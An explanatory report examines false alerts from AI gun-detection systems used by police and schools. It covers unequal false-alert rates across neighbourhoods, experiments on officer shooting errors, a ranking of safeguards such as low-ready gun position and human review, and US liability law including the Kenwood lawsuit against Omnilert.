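Equally accurate software can produce unequal numbers of false alerts. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same population and use the same gun detector, but one has three times as many cameras. If every camera produces false alerts at the same rate, residents of that neighbourhood will face three times as many false alerts.

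A 2025 study cited in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) found that surveillance technology in American schools was more common in large, urban high schools with more minority and low-income students. The finding covers surveillance technology in general, so the pattern for gun detection alone could be different.

There is a good argument for putting more sensors where there is more gun violence. People there have more to gain from an early warning, and a larger share of the alerts will be correct. Ray and Boitey report that 37 percent of Black secondary students agree that they are safe from violence at school, compared with 53 percent of White students. But a higher rate of gun carrying doesn't reduce the number of false alarms about unarmed people, such as a student holding a phone.

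Police records can be uneven in the same way. A Florida school district shared grades and attendance data with police, who used them to list "potential future criminals". The school board ended the arrangement after protests. An officer who saw a student's name on such a list before meeting them might expect trouble even if the student had done nothing wrong. The gunshot alerts in Chicago had a similar effect on whole areas, where some officers cited past alerts as a reason to frisk people.

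Testing software for skin-tone bias wouldn't reveal bias by neighbourhood. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked AI models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, whether incidents in home-camera videos warranted calling the police. The models were more likely to flag incidents in minority neighbourhoods, according to Notebookcheck's *AI systems like GPT-4 and Gemini misinterpreting Ring Camera footage*. In MIT's *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance*, Dana Calacci, one of the researchers, warns that a firm might test for skin-tone bias and never notice the neighbourhood bias. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, but a company could still fail to test for bias by neighbourhood.

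### Would an alert change an officer's own bias?

Johnson's Study 3 provides the best evidence that advance information can reduce bias. The racial difference in the students' errors disappeared when a message gave each man's race beforehand, whether or not the message also described him as armed. Officers' slight initial lean towards shooting Black men disappeared too.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who know a man's race in advance have time to control the stereotypes it brings to mind. Someone who sees his race and the object at the same moment has to deal with both in about half a second.

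AI alerts may not have this benefit. The students' message about race was always correct, whereas many alerts don't mention race. Johnson and colleagues estimated that dispatchers had given the person's race in only 29 percent of police killings. The evidence for officers is also thin. Even without the messages, the number of errors they made did not differ significantly between Black and White men, so the experiment couldn't show that messages removed a difference in whom they shot.

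The Milwaukee results make the explanation look even weaker. In most of those videos, officers could see the suspect for many seconds before he pulled anything out, so they had plenty of time to register his race. They still made more mistakes with unarmed Black suspects who behaved calmly.

An alert could bring back a bias that training had suppressed. Singh and colleagues had some students practise the shooter task, which normally removes the racial difference in their criterion for shooting. When the students repeated the task while listening to numbers and saying whether each was higher or lower than the one before, the racial bias returned. An officer who has to follow a radio or earpiece while watching someone's hands faces a similar distraction, but nobody has tested whether it has the same effect on trained police.

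Alerts could also reduce bias before an officer arrives. Some people call 911 because they find a Black stranger frightening, and if a camera system checked for a gun and found none, the dispatcher might have a reason to doubt the caller. This would help only if the dispatch centre used the cameras to check such calls, and most systems add new alerts without checking 911 calls.

### How equal treatment can lead to unequal shootings

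The weapon warnings in Johnson's experiments were equally reliable for Black and White men, so the results don't show what happens when warnings are less reliable for one group. We can work this out from the officers' error rates in Study 3.

Suppose 1,000 unarmed men in group A and 1,000 in group B each meet an officer who must decide in a split second whether to shoot. The software has wrongly flagged 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The officers have no racial bias and treat all alerts alike.

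| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed men (assumed) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Men with a false alert (assumed) | 100 | 300 |
| Shot after a false alert, at 21.7% | 22 | 65 |
| Shot with no alert, at 13.3% | 120 | 93 |
| **Total shot** | **141** | **158** |

The officers shoot about 12 percent more men from group B than from the other group. An investigator who looked only at how officers responded to false alerts would find no bias, because they shoot 21.7 percent of the falsely flagged men in each group. The totals come from a laboratory task, so only the comparison between the groups is useful.

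The alerts could still leave a smaller racial gap in shootings than there was before. Without messages, Johnson's students shot 48 more unarmed Black men than White men per 1,000. If advance information removed this bias completely, and the students then received false alerts at the rates in the table, their own error rates imply that they would shoot about 21 more men per 1,000 from group B than from the other group. The gap would return to 48 per 1,000 only if the two groups' false-alert rates differed by about 45 percentage points.

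That calculation assumes officers would have met all these men anyway, but camera alerts often cause the encounter. If police approached only the flagged men, and the same share of encounters in each group led to a split-second decision, they would shoot three times as many unarmed men from group B. No change in the officers' own bias could make up for this unless they trusted alerts about group B less than alerts about group A. Few officers would have the data to do that well, and they would have to treat identical alerts differently by race.

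### The cycle of bias

Unequal alerts could also get worse over time. In *How behavioral science interventions can disrupt the cycle of bias*, Dittmann, Dobson and Schweitzer describe a loop in which AI tools give officers biased information, the officers treat people differently because of it, and their incident reports then feed the bias back into the AI. They propose this loop as a framework and don't measure how often it happens.

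The feedback loop is more plausible for risk scores than for cameras. Suppose a false alert sends police to a flat, where a frightened man argues with them. An officer records him as hostile, and the software raises the risk score for the address. The next officers arrive more prepared for a fight, which makes another argument more likely. After a few visits, the police records appear to justify the high score.

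A city might use incident reports to decide where to put its next cameras. If false alerts have already brought more police to one neighbourhood, that neighbourhood will have more reports, so it may get more cameras and more false alerts. The reports wouldn't normally change what a camera detector identifies as a gun, because it learns mainly from labelled pictures.

Dittmann and colleagues propose training and prompts that encourage officers to think more deliberately, consider the other person's point of view and write more detailed reports. Better reports could weaken the loop by recording that the man was unarmed and that the original alert was wrong. But they wouldn't prevent the first false alert or make false alerts equally common for every group.

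## Which safeguards would work?

Holding the gun low is the best-tested safeguard against shooting someone because of a false alert. In a simulator, 64 percent of officers who were already aiming at a man shot him when he pulled out a phone, compared with 30 percent of officers who held their guns at navel level. Good evidence also supports human review, but it only reduces the number of false alerts that reach officers. Most other safeguards are supported only by small experiments or single incidents, or have not been tested.

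The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they would reduce mistaken shootings or the false alerts that lead to them. The order is a matter of judgment. Some low-ranked safeguards are cheap enough to adopt despite the weaker evidence.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holding the gun low | Randomised simulator test, 313 officers | About a tenth of a second |
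| 2 | Human verification | School records; 13,240 machine-flagged security images | Reviewers dismiss some real weapons |
| 3 | Practice at recognising guns | Randomised trial, 87 people | Training time |
| 4 | Cancellations that reach everyone | Simulator test of a similar message; the Kenwood timeline | A wrong cancellation |
| 5 | Higher alert threshold | Basic detection theory | More missed guns |
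| 6 | Telling officers the system's record | Randomised test on sonar images, 70 people | Officers may dismiss a real gun |
| 7 | Withholding danger scores | Calculation from shooter-task results | Officers miss true warnings |
| 8 | Testing, logging and outside audit | Individual cases | Delay and staff time |
| 9 | Sending the image, or saying "unconfirmed" | No direct test | Distraction; false confidence |
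| 10 | Live display of the machine's uncertainty | Experiment with 29 soldiers, with a hint of harm | More wrong "enemy" decisions |

### Before an alert goes out

A customer can reduce false alarms for free by raising the alert threshold, but the software will then miss more guns. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which a simulated aid marked possible naval mines in sonar images for 70 young adults, using either a high or a low threshold. With the high threshold, the aid flagged 12 percent of the images without a mine and missed 22 percent of the mines. With the low threshold, it flagged 24 percent of the harmless images and missed 10 percent of the mines. The aid was equally able to tell mines from harmless images at both thresholds, so raising the threshold reduced false alarms only by missing more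 mines.

The best alert threshold depends on who receives the alerts. If trained staff check every alert, a low threshold mainly adds to their workload. If the software alerts patrol officers directly, an unchecked false alarm can send them towards an unarmed person, so the threshold should be higher.

Buyers also need to know how often the software makes each kind of error on their own cameras. The Maryland Center for School Safety warns that detection depends heavily on how a system is configured, so results from another building may not apply. The centre planned to gather formal evaluations of the technology's effectiveness, bias and privacy for a final report due on 1 December 2026. Those evaluations could save districts some work, but each district would still need to test the software locally.

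Counting false alarms is fairly easy. A school can run the software for several weeks without letting its alerts reach police, and staff can check what it flagged. TechSpot reported that a trial at Hempfield exposed a Wi-Fi sensing system's false alarms in this way. Missed guns are harder to count because real ones are rare. After warning the police, staff would have to carry replicas past the cameras in different light and at different distances. Even if the software caught all 60 replicas in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 5 percent.

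Testing a system delays its use at schools outside the trial. On 8 February 2026, Montgomery County, Maryland, told families about a short trial of AI weapon detection at three high schools. The next day, a 16-year-old shot a classmate at a school outside the trial, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Nobody knows whether the software would have detected the gun in time, but if a system does work, a longer trial leaves students at other schools without its protection for longer.

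### The person who checks the alert

Omnilert's monitoring staff dismissed 96 percent of the objects the software flagged in Baltimore County, so human verification prevents many false alerts. It is also fairly cheap. One Maryland school system told the Maryland Center for School Safety that it paid $2,000 to $5,000 a year for licences and subscriptions, depending on the scale and the monitoring service.

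But reviewers also dismiss some real weapons. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compared inspectors with contraband-detection software on 33,819 images, with an expert rechecking the images to decide who was right. The inspectors cleared 4,473 of the 4,952 images that the software had wrongly flagged (90 percent), but they also cleared 840 of the 8,288 that it had correctly flagged (10 percent).

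The hypothetical reviewers described earlier rejected nine in ten false alarms and kept every real gun, so 47 percent of the remaining alerts were correct. If they made errors at the inspectors' rates, about 46 percent would be correct. Officers would hardly notice the difference, but they would not be told about one in ten of the guns the software detected.

Face-matching experiments show that having a person check a machine's answers doesn't reliably remove its errors. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Working alone, they were right 82 percent of the time. They then saw the answers of a simulated face-recognition system that they knew was right 95 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 91 percent, but they would have done better by copying all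 of the system's answers. They overturned some of its correct answers and failed to correct some of its errors.

Gun-alert reviewers have a different job, because most raw flags are wrong and accepting them all would be dangerous. The face-matching experiments are more relevant to the few flags that look convincing. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that people were usually less accurate when given a wrong label than when given no label. Earlier research described in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that the machine's answer influenced people more when the faces wore masks. A blurred or half-hidden object could well have the same effect on a gun-alert reviewer.

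The software could show the reviewer the picture without a box around the object, record an answer, and only then show what it had flagged. This wouldn't be enough by itself. People in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first, but when a robot disagreed, they usually changed their answer to match the robot's, even though its answers were random. So if a reviewer first answers "no gun" and then changes the answer to "gun", a second person should check the picture without knowing either answer. This second check could delay a correct alert by several seconds.

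Speed makes independent review harder. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied on a machine's labels even when the labels were wrong, although they knew how accurate the system was. ZeroEyes says its visual check takes under one second. A reviewer working that fast has little time to notice that what looks like a gun barrel is the edge of a phone.

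Reviewers could also get worse at spotting guns because they so rarely see a real one. Airport screeners have the same problem, so many airports insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this exposes screeners to threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. Gun-alert companies could do the same with test pictures of guns and gun-like phones, as long as no test alert could reach the police. They could also use the results to limit the length of shifts. In a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, tired operators became more confident in their false alarms.

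### What the message says

An officer could judge an alert better if it included how often such alerts had been right. The mine experiment by Knocton and colleagues tested something similar by telling half the participants the aid's false-alarm rate before they used it. Among those who were not told, an aid that raised more alarms made people readier to report a mine, and their criterion fell from 1.12 with the strict setting to 1.01 with the loose one. Among those who were told, the criterion stayed almost the same, at 1.12 and 1.09.

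Knowing the rate kept people's decision threshold steady and also increased their trust in the aid, but it didn't make them any better at finding mines. Participants were right on 81 or 82 percent of images with the aid and 84 percent in their second block without it.

That information was also poorly worded. Participants with the loose setting were told to expect false alarms on 24 percent of trials, but the true share was 12 percent, because only half the images had no mine and the aid wrongly flagged 24 percent of those. The published script also seems to describe the loose setting as detecting fewer mines, when it detected more. That may be a misprint, but it shows how easily people confuse these rates. A police message should avoid false-alarm rates and give the positive predictive value in plain words, such as "about one in ten of these alerts has been a real gun".

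A simpler change, at almost no cost, would be to call an alert "unconfirmed" when no person has checked it. The alarm industry's sample wording for such an alert is "Analytics Confirmed". The new word probably wouldn't protect people much, because false warnings made participants in Johnson's shooter task shoot more unarmed men even though they knew the warnings were sometimes wrong. But officers would no longer hear an unchecked alert described as confirmed.

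The only close test of a live display of the software's uncertainty, instead of a one-word alert, had discouraging results. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) analysed data from 29 American soldiers doing a version of the virtual-reality task described earlier, in which they judged from camouflage whether an approaching man was a friend or an enemy. This time a box always surrounded him. In some blocks, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the software's estimate of the probability that he was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as he approached.

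The displays had no clear effect on errors overall. But when the figure started far away in unmistakable camouflage, soldiers who called him an enemy were wrong 18 percent of the time with the plain box, 39 percent with the bar and 33 percent with the dots. Gardony and colleagues suggest that soldiers trusted the display more when they couldn't see well. Soldiers answered in only 3.3 seconds on average, so many probably relied on an early, rough estimate.

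This is one of many comparisons in a small study, and chance could explain the result. The margin of error for the plain box runs from 6 to 34 percent, and a coding fault delayed the distant figures by about a second. Still, a bar that is three-quarters full means both "probably an enemy" and "not certain", and a soldier in a hurry may notice only the first. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a consistent result. People choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions used a decision aid more accurately when it explained its calculations, but not when it displayed its confidence. Sending officers the software's raw score is therefore unlikely to help much.

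Sending the image that triggered the alert would let dispatchers or officers judge the object themselves. Omnilert's notifications to school staff can already include video, enlarged images and the alert's status, according to Matthews, but no experiment has tested whether sending such images to officers prevents mistaken shootings. The Kenwood principal enlarged the image and still thought it worth reporting, so officers could find a misleading picture more convincing than a vague radio call. A dispatcher can study the image more easily than an officer who is driving, preferably as a short clip without a box around the object.

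There is a stronger case for making sure cancellations reach everyone. At Kenwood, the correct assessment had been made 11 minutes before the principal's report reached the police precinct. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The inspector also told the district to review how many people receive alerts.

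Sending alerts to fewer people reduces the chance that someone acts on a cancelled one, but it increases the chance that nobody notices a real one. Maryland school systems send alerts to several people for that reason. A district could still alert several people and make every copy show the alert's current status, so that anyone opening an old link would see "cancelled" across the picture. The 911 centre would also need to see that status, so that a dispatcher could check it before sending officers to a school over a reported gun.

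Taylor's dispatch experiment suggests that a message cancelling the alert could affect the decision to shoot. In that experiment, a report that the man seemed to be on the phone made officers much less likely to shoot him. "Alert cancelled" is less specific and may work less well. A cancellation can also be wrong, so officers should hear "reviewers saw no gun" rather than "there is no gun".

### What the officer does

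In September 2016, police in El Cajon, California, answered a call about a man walking in traffic and "not acting like himself". Alfred Olango, 38, kept one hand in his pocket and refused orders to take it out. An officer pointed a gun at him and kept giving orders. When Olango pulled out a vaping device and extended it towards the officer with both hands, the officer shot and killed him.

Taylor describes this case in the paper on muzzle position, which tests whether officers make fewer such mistakes if they hold the gun lower while they wait. The 313 officers, from 23 agencies in three states, all heard the same call about a possible trespasser who "appears to be holding a gun". Taylor randomly assigned each officer to one of three starting positions: aiming at the man, holding the gun level with the breastbone (high-ready), or holding it at the navel (low-ready).

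The man appeared on a screen 10 feet away with his hands in his jacket pockets, and the officer had no cover. After six seconds he jerked out his right hand and pointed either a gun or a phone. American Cop, a police magazine, gives the results for each position:

| Starting position | Shot the man with the phone | Average time to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming | 64% | 0.51 seconds |
| High-ready | 57% | 0.55 seconds |
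| Low-ready | 30% | 0.62 seconds |

Every officer shot the man when he had a gun. If Taylor divided the officers evenly, about 52 in each position saw him with a phone. Allowing for chance alone, the true difference in the rate of mistaken shootings between aiming and low-ready could be anywhere from about 16 to 52 percentage points.

This evidence is unusually relevant because all the officers had heard a report of a gun, false or true, before they saw the man, as they would after a false AI alert. The low-ready shooting rate is close to the 28 percent rate among officers in Taylor's earlier experiment who heard no update. Lowering the gun might therefore cancel most of the effect of a false report, but comparing two separate experiments can't establish this.

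Taylor suggests several reasons. The officer's raised arms and gun may hide the man's hands, so the officer sees only a sudden movement of the upper body. Raising a lowered gun also takes a moment, in which the officer can recognise the phone and stop. A lower gun may make it easier to talk to the man, because he can see the officer's face. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

Holding the gun at low-ready delays an officer's shot by 0.11 seconds. That delay is small but matters against a real attacker, because even officers who are already aiming often can't fire first. Taylor called for more research and strongly advised departments against policies that restrict where officers point their guns, Police1 reported. A department could follow that advice by teaching low-ready as the usual position when a person's hands are hidden and leaving officers free to aim when they see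 a weapon.

This might prevent more than a few shootings. Taylor cites Los Angeles police figures in which 30 of 211 shooting incidents from 2013 to 2017, or 14 percent, involved officers who wrongly perceived a deadly threat. A study of Philadelphia counted 35 such cases among 385.

Distance and cover should help for a similar reason. An officer behind a car can more safely wait until the object is clearly visible, and people in shooter tasks make far fewer errors when they have more time. But no experiment described here has tested distance or cover after a false alert. If the alert is right and the gunman is already attacking people, keeping back also gives him more time to hurt them.

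Officers can also practise what to look for. *Improving the Accuracy of Firearm Identification* (Martaindale, 2021), the randomised trial described earlier, found that brief practice at identifying guns reduced errors. *When failure is not an option* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) tested a broader course, covering awareness of the scene and where to look, on 45 senior police officers. The same team repeated the training with 52 cadets in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (2024), and the cadets responded faster. But nobody in that experiment shot an unarmed person, so it couldn't show whether the course prevents that mistake.

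More training isn't always better. In *A Reasonable Officer*, each higher level of training was associated with 37 percent higher odds of shooting a person who held a knife but threatened only self-harm. The study didn't assign training at random, so the training may not have caused these errors, but the result is a good reason to test a course before making it compulsory.

Officers could train on simulated calls in which the alert is sometimes wrong. Johnson's participants had similar practice, since they learned after every decision whether they had been right, yet false warnings still affected them. If nearly all the practice alerts were false, officers might also learn to ignore real ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. It seems safer to train officers to respond to any alert by keeping their distance, lowering their gun and watching the person's hands, because those habits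 don't depend on guessing whether the software is right.

Current training is mostly about procedure. Maryland school systems reported that vendors' courses for people who operate weapon detection systems last from an hour to a day. After Kenwood, Baltimore County Public Schools promised to add reminders about alerts to its annual safety training, and the county police promised to remind school officers of the after-hours rules. The inspector wanted sessions twice a year for the district's senior staff and the police.

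### After the encounter

Police departments should record exactly what an officer heard and saw before arriving, because officers may not mention it afterwards, as in Taylor's dispatch experiment. A useful log would include the alert's wording, picture and score, the reviewer's answer, the time of any cancellation, and whether the officer drew or fired. Nobody has shown that such logs reduce shootings, but without them a department can't tell whether its other safeguards work.

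Publishing false alerts would let other buyers learn from them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, already lists the false alarm at Parkville High School, citing Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). But a collection built from news stories will miss false alerts that reporters never heard about, and calculating a false-alert rate would also require a count of all alerts. Secrecy rules can limit publication too. Maryland's public-records law protects from disclosure the information about individual schools that the Maryland Center for School Safety collects, so the center's study omits it. A state could still publish totals for each vendor without naming a school or revealing which cameras have poor coverage.

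An outside auditor can find problems that a district would rather not disclose, such as the missing training records in Baltimore County. The district agreed to adopt the Maryland inspector's recommendations, but the inspector began investigating only after complaints about Kenwood. Regular audits could find such gaps earlier if auditors examine results. Daniel Young of Circadian Risk, a security company, has suggested a national index of how many districts comply with a new school security standard. A district could score well on that index and still send police a false alert every month, so auditors should also check a sample of alerts and trace each one through to the officer who received it.

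### Should officers receive danger scores at all?

The strongest proposal is to stop sending officers any score of how dangerous a particular person is. An officer can compare a plate-reader alert with the car ahead, but cannot check a high danger score at the roadside. If the score is wrong, the officer may find out only by confronting the person while expecting violence.

Withholding a true warning can get people killed. If a man has threatened to shoot the next police officer who comes to his door, officers sent there need to know. They might then stay behind cover and call him outside instead of walking up to the house.

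We can use Johnson's shooter task to estimate how accurate warnings must be to do more good than harm. For officers in Study 3, a correct warning cut the rate of missed guns by 10.5 percentage points, and a false one raised the rate of mistaken shootings by 8.4 points. We assume that armed and unarmed people are equally likely to force a split-second decision. If the two errors are equally bad, more than 44 percent of warnings must be correct. If shooting an unarmed person is twice as bad as missing a gun, the threshold rises to 62 percent. If missing a gun is twice as bad, it falls to 29 percent.

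These break-even points are rough, and they leave out what officers could do with a warning before the split-second decision. But no public evidence shows that any danger score reaches even the lowest one. Before officers see a vendor's scores, the vendor should have to show how often people with a red rating turn out to be armed.

Instead of a threat score, a dispatcher can give officers a specific fact with its date and source, such as "his sister says he threatened officers with a shotgun last Tuesday". Officers can then ask whether he still has the shotgun or has moved, while a red light gives them no details to ask about. The software could still help the dispatcher find that report in old records, as long as a person reads it before it goes out over the radio. This would take time on urgent calls, and a busy dispatcher might leave out something important, so a department would need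 to test this approach against its current practice.

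## Who is responsible when an officer acts on a wrong alert?

In the United States, an officer who shoots an unarmed person after a wrong alert may not have broken the law, because judges consider what a reasonable officer would have believed, even if that belief was false. The injured person or their family can also sue the company that made the software and the people who passed on the alert, but each of them can blame someone else's mistake. The students whom police handcuffed at Kenwood High School are suing all of them together.

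### What the officer believed

The constitutional test comes from the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in Graham v. Connor. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car, and other officers handcuffed and injured Graham before learning that nothing had happened in the shop. The Court ruled that force in a stop or arrest is unconstitutional if it is objectively unreasonable from the perspective of an officer at the scene, without hindsight.

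Judges consider the facts "then known to the officer", as the Supreme Court put it in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). If a dispatcher reports a man with a gun but the man is holding a phone, a judge would ask how a reasonable officer who had heard that report would have understood the man's movements. The false alert therefore helps the officer's defence. It helps less if the officer had reason to doubt it, such as a cancellation or a long run of false alerts from the same school.

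An officer who hears only "man with a gun" has a better defence than one who hears that unchecked software flagged an object, although the second message is more accurate. This gives police departments an incentive not to tell officers that an alert came from software.

States can set stricter rules. Since 2020, California has allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary, and judges also consider what the officer did leading up to the shooting.

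### Before the moment of threat

The Barnes case began with a radio alert about a car with unpaid tolls. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped the car in April 2016 and ordered the driver, Ashtian Barnes, to get out, but Barnes started to drive away. Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots into the car, killing Barnes.

The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. In May 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told judges to also consider all relevant earlier events. These can help either side, because they may show why an ambiguous movement looked threatening or why it should have looked innocent.

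An alert is one of those earlier events. A lawyer defending an officer can use it to explain why a hand coming out of a pocket looked like an attack. The family's lawyer can point to what the officer saw after the alert, such as a teenager chatting calmly with friends. But a cancellation that never reached the officer has little bearing on whether that officer acted reasonably, even if ten colleagues had received it.

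The Court left open whether it matters that an officer helped create the danger. Felix argued that an officer who makes a mistake doesn't lose the right to self-defence. The question matters for AI threat alerts because an officer might respond to one by driving right up to a suspect. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three other justices, wrote separately to stress how dangerous traffic stops are and how few safe options officers have when a driver pulls away. Those four may be reluctant to hold an officer's earlier choices against them.

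An earlier case shows another way to hold officers responsible for the danger they create. In 2010, Los Angeles County deputies searching for a wanted man entered a shack without a warrant. Angel Mendez, who lived there, picked up a BB gun to move it, and the deputies shot him and his partner. In County of Los Angeles v. Mendez (2017), the Supreme Court held that reasonable force does not become excessive merely because an earlier violation by the officers provoked it. But the Court allowed the couple to seek damages for injuries caused by the unlawful entry, and they later won on that basis. Someone shot during an unlawful stop could try the same argument, even if the shooting was reasonable.

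### Relying on someone else's word

Officers often act on information they haven't checked themselves. In United States v. Hensley (1985), police in Ohio had circulated a flyer naming a robbery suspect and warning other departments to consider him armed and dangerous. Officers in Kentucky stopped him because of it. The Supreme Court allowed such stops if the department issuing the flyer had reasonable suspicion, which is more than a hunch but less than the probable cause needed for an arrest. If it didn't, the stop would be unlawful, though the officers who made it might still have a good-faith defence against a lawsuit.

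This rule is harder to apply when the original suspicion comes from software. A judge would have to decide whether the machine's flag, a reviewer's quick look or the caller's own view of the picture was enough. At Kenwood, the safety staff and the principal disagreed about the same alert.

A report of a gun doesn't always justify a search. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers frisked him and found one. The Supreme Court unanimously held the frisk unlawful because the officers had no good reason to trust the caller, and it refused to make an exception for guns. The Court left open whether officials may search people on weaker evidence in places such as schools and airports.

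A camera alert is easier to check than an anonymous call because it comes from a known source and includes a picture. But if such alerts have a poor record, as Omnilert's unreviewed flags did in Baltimore County, a judge would have good reason to give them little weight. A reviewed alert is stronger evidence, though police or their lawyers would need to know how often reviewed alerts had been right.

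In Herring v. United States (2009), the Supreme Court also considered a cancellation that didn't reach the officer. An Alabama officer had arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer still listed a warrant withdrawn five months earlier. A clerk discovered the mistake within minutes, but the officer had already found drugs and a gun. The Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence because the error was isolated carelessness, and it suggested that reckless or systematic errors could be treated differently. The ruling concerned evidence in a criminal trial, not compensation. Still, a police department that repeatedly acts on cancelled alerts would struggle to describe each case as an isolated mistake.

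### The plate nobody checked

The closest ruling on a machine's mistake is *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 2009, a license plate reader misread a 3 as a 7 and identified Denise Green's Lexus as stolen. Sergeant Ja Han Kim stopped the car without checking the plate by eye. Officers held Green at gunpoint, forced her to her knees, handcuffed her and detained her for up to 20 minutes. They released her after running the correct plate number.

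A lower court had ruled for the police without a trial. The appeals court reversed it because a reasonable jury could find that the officers had unlawfully detained Green, arrested her without cause and used excessive force. The EFF, a digital-rights group, took the ruling to mean that a plate-reader alert isn't enough for a stop unless a person verifies it. That is sensible advice to police, but it goes a little beyond the decision, which left the question to a jury.

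Green's case made later lawsuits easier to bring. Officers usually have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless earlier rulings had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit denied officers this protection at that stage of the case. It held that, after Green and a 1996 ruling, officers should have known they could be liable for a high-risk stop based only on reasonable suspicion that a car was stolen.

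These rulings don't bind courts in Maryland, and they only partly fit gun alerts. Kim could have read the plate in front of him, but officers rarely have such a simple way to check for a gun. A report of a gun is also a better reason to draw a weapon than a report of a stolen car. The rulings would apply best to an officer who had the picture but didn't look at it, or who could have asked whether the alert was still active but didn't.

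### The Kenwood lawsuit

The four students filed Allen v. Omnilert in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. Their claims include negligence, false arrest, false imprisonment, and unreasonable search and seizure, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026). The table lists the main claims and how each defendant could try to blame others.

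| Defendant | What the students allege | Whom the defendant could blame |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | It provided its gun-detection service negligently | School staff, who reported an alert that others had cancelled |
| School board and officials | They had no adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert | Omnilert, for the false alert and the way it displayed cancellations |
| County and police | Officers stopped and searched the students unlawfully | The people who reported a person with a weapon |

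The students want compensation and punitive damages. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students also want the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar software until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. They allege in their complaint that officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026).

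Omnilert apologised to the students and said the incident should not have happened. But it defended its product, arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, so the software is built to send anything that could be a gun to trained people. It added that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. The school system declined to comment on the lawsuit.

Omnilert's best argument is that the alert was over before anyone called the police. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says the students will have to prove a direct link between the company's product and the harm to win their case (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*). She thinks the later actions of school officials and police don't necessarily erase the company's own negligence.

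In negligence cases, much depends on whether the later mistake was foreseeable. A company that sends a picture of a supposed gun to fifteen people can foresee that one of them will call the police. The students can also tie the principal's mistake to the product's design by citing the state inspector's criticism of how the alerts displayed cancellations. But Matthews reports that the inspector also blamed weak school procedures that let cancelled alerts reach police as active threats. A jury could find both the company and the school system negligent.

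The officers had not seen the cancellation, according to the complaint as Simpson describes it, so they can say that they reasonably relied on a colleague's report. That defence is weaker for their treatment of three of the four students. The software flagged an object in Taki Allen's hand, but officers handcuffed and searched his friends too. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues that police need a separate reason to suspect each person they stop, and that standing near someone in an alert isn't one. The officers could reply that one person in a group can pass a gun to another, but they would have to explain why that justified handcuffs and a full search.

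Omnilert also faces the opposite complaint in Nashville, where a student is suing over a gun its software didn't detect. If courts made vendors pay for missed guns but never for false alarms, vendors would have a financial reason to lower the alert threshold and leave schools and police to deal with the consequences of more false alarms.

### How everyone can be partly to blame

No one was convicted over Tamir Rice's death in Cleveland. A grand jury declined to charge the officer who fired, and the prosecutor blamed a series of errors and miscommunications by everyone involved. The city paid Rice's family $6 million without admitting wrongdoing. It gave the dispatcher who had left out the caller's doubts an eight-day suspension, and later dismissed the officer for giving false information on his job application.

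An AI alert would add more people to the chain that passes a report to an officer. Federal civil-rights law makes it hard to hold the whole chain responsible, because it mostly judges each officer separately. Someone who carelessly passes on a wrong report usually hasn't violated the Constitution, and the officer who believes it may have acted reasonably. Under Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), the city has to pay for its employees' violations only if the injured person shows that the city's own policy or custom caused them.

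State negligence law can fill some of this gap. The negligence claims in the Kenwood case are important because they allow a jury to consider whether the company and the school system took reasonable care, even if every officer behaved reasonably. Settlements can also compensate victims, but they set no legal precedent. In 2024, Aurora, Colorado, agreed to pay $1.9 million to Brittney Gilliam's family, whom police had held at gunpoint after a wrong license plate match.

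### Rules written for AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems before they cause harm. Since February 2025 it has banned software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Software that also uses other evidence is generally "high-risk", meaning it is legal but subject to extra duties.

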